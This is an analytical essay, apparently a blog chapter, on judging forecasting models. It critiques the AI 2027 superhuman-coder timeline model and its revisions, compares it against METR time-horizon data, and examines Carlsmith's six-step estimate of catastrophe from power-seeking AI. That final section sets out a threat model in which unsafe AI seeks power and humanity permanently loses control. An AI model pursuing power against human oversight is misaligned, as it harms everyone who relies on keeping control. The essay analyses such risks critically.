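Cognitive Edge's blog post *Stupor Crunchers* (2007) argues against the idea that statistics should replace expertise. It describes how market research led studio executives to turn down the sitcom *Everybody Loves Raymond*, until one of them overruled the data and the show went on to make $1 billion. The post acknowledges that executives' hunches have also produced expensive flops. It concludes that we should trust neither intuition nor analysis, which is useful advice only if there is an alternative to both.

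There is often a better alternative. A simpler model may beat both the elaborate one and the expert. Many building codes rely on elaborate models that treat earthquakes as random draws, and Stark notes that three recent destructive earthquakes struck areas that the resulting maps had marked as relatively safe. He reports that a much simpler rule predicts earthquakes quite well. After any earthquake above a certain size, it predicts another within a set distance and number of days. Engineers can't use that rule to decide how strong to make a building for the next 50 years, so it can replace the elaborate model only for some purposes.

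Another option is to use a baseline, such as the past rate. If the experts' 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, an analyst can also keep the model and widen the ranges. The answer may then be too vague to guide a decision, but the board will at least know it is too vague.

Some decisions don't need a forecast. *Risk and uncertainty in the digital ecosystem* (van den Berg, 2026) distinguishes the uncertainty in a daily subway journey, which a commuter can measure by keeping records, from the chance of a falling coconut killing a man on holiday. For cyber threats that can't be measured this way, van den Berg recommends adding preparedness and secure design to risk management. Stark similarly suggests asking how best to spend $10 million on strengthening a building, instead of how to give it a 90% chance of lasting a century.

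These plans still involve judgments about risk. A firm that spends its money on backups instead of better locks has judged which failures matter most, and Hubbard could fairly ask how it decided. But the firm may be able to rank two measures without knowing the probability of either failure, and good backups are useful after many kinds of attack.

### Which flaws are disqualifying

The calculator behind the breast cancer guideline uses eight facts about a woman, including her age and how many close relatives have had the disease. Manski and Sheshinski note that it leaves out others, such as how old those relatives were when they fell ill and how much alcohol the woman drinks. These are real flaws, and a doctor who knows the missing facts might estimate her risk more accurately. The doctor might also give those facts too much weight and estimate it less accurately. An omitted factor is a reason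 to compare the doctor's estimates with the calculator's, and the calculator's could easily be more accurate.

A flaw is much more damaging if it makes a model's output barely depend on the evidence. Suppose a breach model averages a firm's own record with an expert's guess of 20% a year, and gives the guess 98% of the weight. A firm with no breaches in ten years gets 19.6%, and one with breaches in five of those years gets 20.6%. The model appears to use each firm's history, but it returns roughly the expert's guess for both.

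An analyst can find this flaw without waiting for outcomes, by changing the evidence and seeing whether the output changes by a sensible amount. That makes the check especially useful for rare events and distant forecasts. Critics of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, have made this kind of objection to its timeline model.

A model that fails the check may still give accurate answers. The prediction "Nudges have no effect" ignores the details of every nudge, yet it was more accurate than the specialists' forecasts. When such a model is accurate, the accuracy comes from the constant, and the rest of the model adds nothing. The sensible response is to discard the rest, treat the 20% as one person's guess, and compare that guess with the past rate and any other available forecasts.

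## Whether AI timeline and risk models pass the test

In April 2025 a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Part of the story's appeal was its research supplements, which included a quantitative model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. The group used the term for an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast as a human and 30 times as cheaply.

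### A curve that reaches infinity

The model's main input came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then has an AI attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from how long a task takes skilled people. The AI's 80% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 80%.

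In April 2025 the longest 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the model's main forecasters, each guessed how long it would have to get before an AI counted as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of human work and Lifland chose ten years. They gave about 40% of the probability to a curve in which the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. They gave another 40% or so to a faster curve, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. On the faster curve, the doubling times add up to a finite number:

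4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months. Counting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite by January 2029, wherever it started.

The first *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The table uses this formula to compare the two curves and counts 2,000 hours of work as a year. It leaves out the part of the model that sped up every curve by assuming AI would help with AI research.

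| Starting horizon | Target | Fixed doublings | Shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

The last row is absurd. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon can't do anything, yet on the faster curve it reaches a ten-year horizon only eight months later than an AI that starts at 15 minutes. It takes 44 months to reach 15 minutes, then about one more month to reach infinity.

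### The critique

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out the problem in June 2025, in a critique almost as long as the model's own write-up. A Reddit user had put 15 nanoseconds into the authors' code and still got a median arrival date of 2035. (Most of the simulated runs used other curves, which is why the date is later than 2029.)

titotal also objected that the 10% had no uncertainty attached, although few numbers in the model matter more. METR had only 11 data points at the time. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to them and found that both matched the past about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, when the other had reached a horizon of only a few months.

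Other complaints were about the write-up. The authors preferred a second version of the model, which was supposed to start from scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to those scores, but the code didn't use the curve. It used dates that the forecasters had typed in. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the write-up listed the dates. A graph that the authors had shared widely didn't come from the model.

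titotal offered no rival forecast. The critique ended by advising people to choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if they turned out to be wrong.

### Who commits the fallacy

Lifland thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for the mistakes titotal had found and agreed to correct several. But he defended publishing the model as the "least bad" one available, and asked which better model people should use. A response on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, made Hubbard's point that people who reject a model are still using one, such as "staying in your current job is usually the right move". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that titotal was holding the model to the standards of physics, when people have to make decisions about AI now.

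These replies rebut one part of titotal's critique, the demand that the model have either a strong theory behind it or a good fit to past data before anyone bases decisions on it. No forecast of superhuman AI clearly meets that standard, including the forecast that it is many decades away. Someone who drops the model for this reason and carries on as if AI will change little commits the Exsupero Ursus fallacy.

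The advice about robust plans avoids the fallacy because it names an alternative, but it's hard to apply. Lifland replied that nobody can tell which plans are robust without a vague idea of how likely each future is. The EA Forum response gave the example of someone who wants to work on AI policy. If superhuman AI is a few years away, they should probably go into government immediately, but if it is 30 years away, they should build up expertise first. A compromise might work badly in both cases.

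The 15-nanosecond objection doesn't commit the fallacy either, because it shows that the faster curve barely responds to evidence. Mowshowitz conceded that the model breaks when started from 15 nanoseconds, but thought this irrelevant because the forecast only used a 15-minute start. The same problem appears at realistic values, however. If METR had measured 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the faster curve would have reached Lifland's ten-year target less than one month later, compared with 4.5 months later for the fixed curve.

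The missing uncertainty was also a flaw, but it was easy to repair. Mowshowitz agreed that nearly all the inputs needed wider ranges, and added that wider ranges make early dates more likely as well as late ones.

The mistakes in the write-up matter because readers trust a curve fitted to data more than a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, later explained that the team first set the story in 2027 because that was his median estimate. He based it on general arguments and a crude early version of the model. The team then worked on the story and the model in parallel, and put about 5% as much effort into the timelines model as into the story. A reader who rejects the model is therefore left with the authors' judgment, which mostly determined the date.

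The defenders hadn't proved their case either. Calling the model "least bad" means claiming that it is more accurate than the alternatives, but as of June 2025 nobody had scored it against any of them. One obvious alternative was METR's plain trend line, which required far fewer guesses.

### What the authors changed

Lifland's revised model of June 2025 replaced the single 10% figure with a range and often had the faster growth start at a longer horizon. Its two versions gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, though they still gave a 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027. The revision also dropped one argument for faster growth, that companies were releasing AI systems sooner after training them. titotal had shown that the shorter delays made progress look faster than it was.

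The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025 and has kept revising it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead wrote that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In the simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

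months left = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which means spring 2028. Unlike the old curve, this estimate changes sensibly with the evidence. It rises to 33 months if current uplift is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, and falls to 13 months if it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. But 13 to 33 months is a wide range, and the survey only measures how much programmers think AI helps them.

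Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, so any optimism he has could affect them all.

Lifland distrusted the 2025 model enough to set his own median at 2030, when the model's was December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. His judgment may therefore prove more accurate than his model, but neither date has arrived.

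### The scored record

People have scored many forecasts about nearer events. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. An AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

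Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The group's median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving subjects such as the price of hydrogen, so the result doesn't mean that "no change" is a good forecast for AI, where it would have missed every benchmark gain.

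An earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. The experts' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, mostly overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on its quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. It predicted a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, for example, but the best AI scored 74.5%. Its revenue forecast was closer, with $18 billion in annualised revenue predicted for the leading company and about $20 billion reached by OpenAI. Forecasters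 in a separate survey underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

By August 2026 the authors had raised their estimate to 70–90% of the predicted pace, though they had also removed some old predictions from the calculation. In their story, AI was speeding up AI software research by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026. A METR study that November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The two measures aren't quite the same, but the prediction looks good.

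Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, adapted the 2025 model and got later dates. A year afterwards, the company wrote that the scenario had felt farfetched but that many of its predictions now seemed close to reality.

The grading also found that METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. (It had grown at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph shared by mistake.) Eight months is too short to test the faster curve, so the close match is not strong support for it. From 15 minutes in April 2025, the horizon would reach 51 minutes by December if its doubling time stayed fixed and 54 if it shrank. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists GPT-5.2, released that month, at 66 minutes, with a margin of error from 32 to 132.

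The curves are further apart by the end of 2026, and we can compare them with an expert forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra guessed 24 because growth seemed to have sped up. After an AI released in February reached about 12 hours, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100.

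METR published new results in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best AI systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The table compares the forecasts with that result. The two curves from *AI 2027* start from the five-hour record of November 2025 and again leave out any speed-up from AI research.

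| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Long-run trend | just under 20 hours |
| Cotra in January | 24 hours |
| *AI 2027*, fixed 4.5-month doublings | about 36 hours |
| *AI 2027*, shrinking doublings | about 80 hours |
| Cotra in February | over 100 hours |
| METR's result in November | about 40 hours |

The closest forecast is a plain exponential, and the disputed curve is too high by a factor of two. But the long-run trend, also a plain exponential, is too low by about the same factor. Choosing a simple curve wasn't enough, because the forecaster also had to judge whether the recent speed-up would last. *AI 2027* judged that well in April 2025, though it also gave a lot of weight to a worse curve.

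One comparison isn't conclusive, especially since METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found a more serious problem for anyone extrapolating from 2025. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth before April 2025 may have come from crossing this easy stretch. Beyond 30 minutes, each doubling adds roughly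 the same difficulty, which gives no support to the idea that doublings keep getting easier. (Nobody has comparable data for tasks lasting years.)

The full title of METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. As of December 2026, AI is much stronger at work that a computer can check than at work that needs judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. A superhuman coder would need to do an AI researcher's whole job, so a long horizon on software tasks may not be enough. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, which is still three months away.

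### Extinction risk

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made one of the best-known quantitative estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. He divided the path to a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that plans and pursues goals, at an affordable cost | 65% |
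| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe versions seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps gives about 5%, an estimate he raised to over 10% in 2022. Small changes to the probabilities have a large effect on the result. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, while raising each by ten, with the last capped at 100%, gives almost 13%. It is hard to argue that anyone can tell 40% from 50% on questions like these.

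Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of AI causing human extinction are too unreliable for governments to base policy on. There are no past cases to count and no tested theory from which to calculate the risk, so the estimates are essentially opinion. They recommended policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates.

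Treating the risk as zero because Carlsmith's number is unreliable would be the Exsupero Ursus fallacy, since zero is also an untested estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this by recommending policies that don't depend on the number. Their approach works well for precautions with small downsides, such as better security at AI companies. It helps less with a precaution that has very large downsides, such as halting the development of advanced AI for a decade, because whether that is justified depends heavily on how large the risk is.

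The 2022 tournament tested one possible solution, trusting the risk estimates of people who forecast nearer events well. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about high estimates, but it equally weakens the case for relying on superforecasters' low ones.

Waiting won't settle it either. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. If humanity gets to 2070 safely, a forecast of 5% will have a Brier score of 0.0025 and a forecast of 0.1% will have one of 0.000001. Both scores are excellent, and survival was very likely under both forecasts, so the outcome would hardly favour one over the other.

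Some of Carlsmith's steps are easier to check than the total. Progress since 2021 makes 65% look low for the first step, and raising it to 95% would increase the total from about 5% to 7.5%. Performance on week-long software tasks is much weaker evidence about the fifth step, whether people would permanently lose control.
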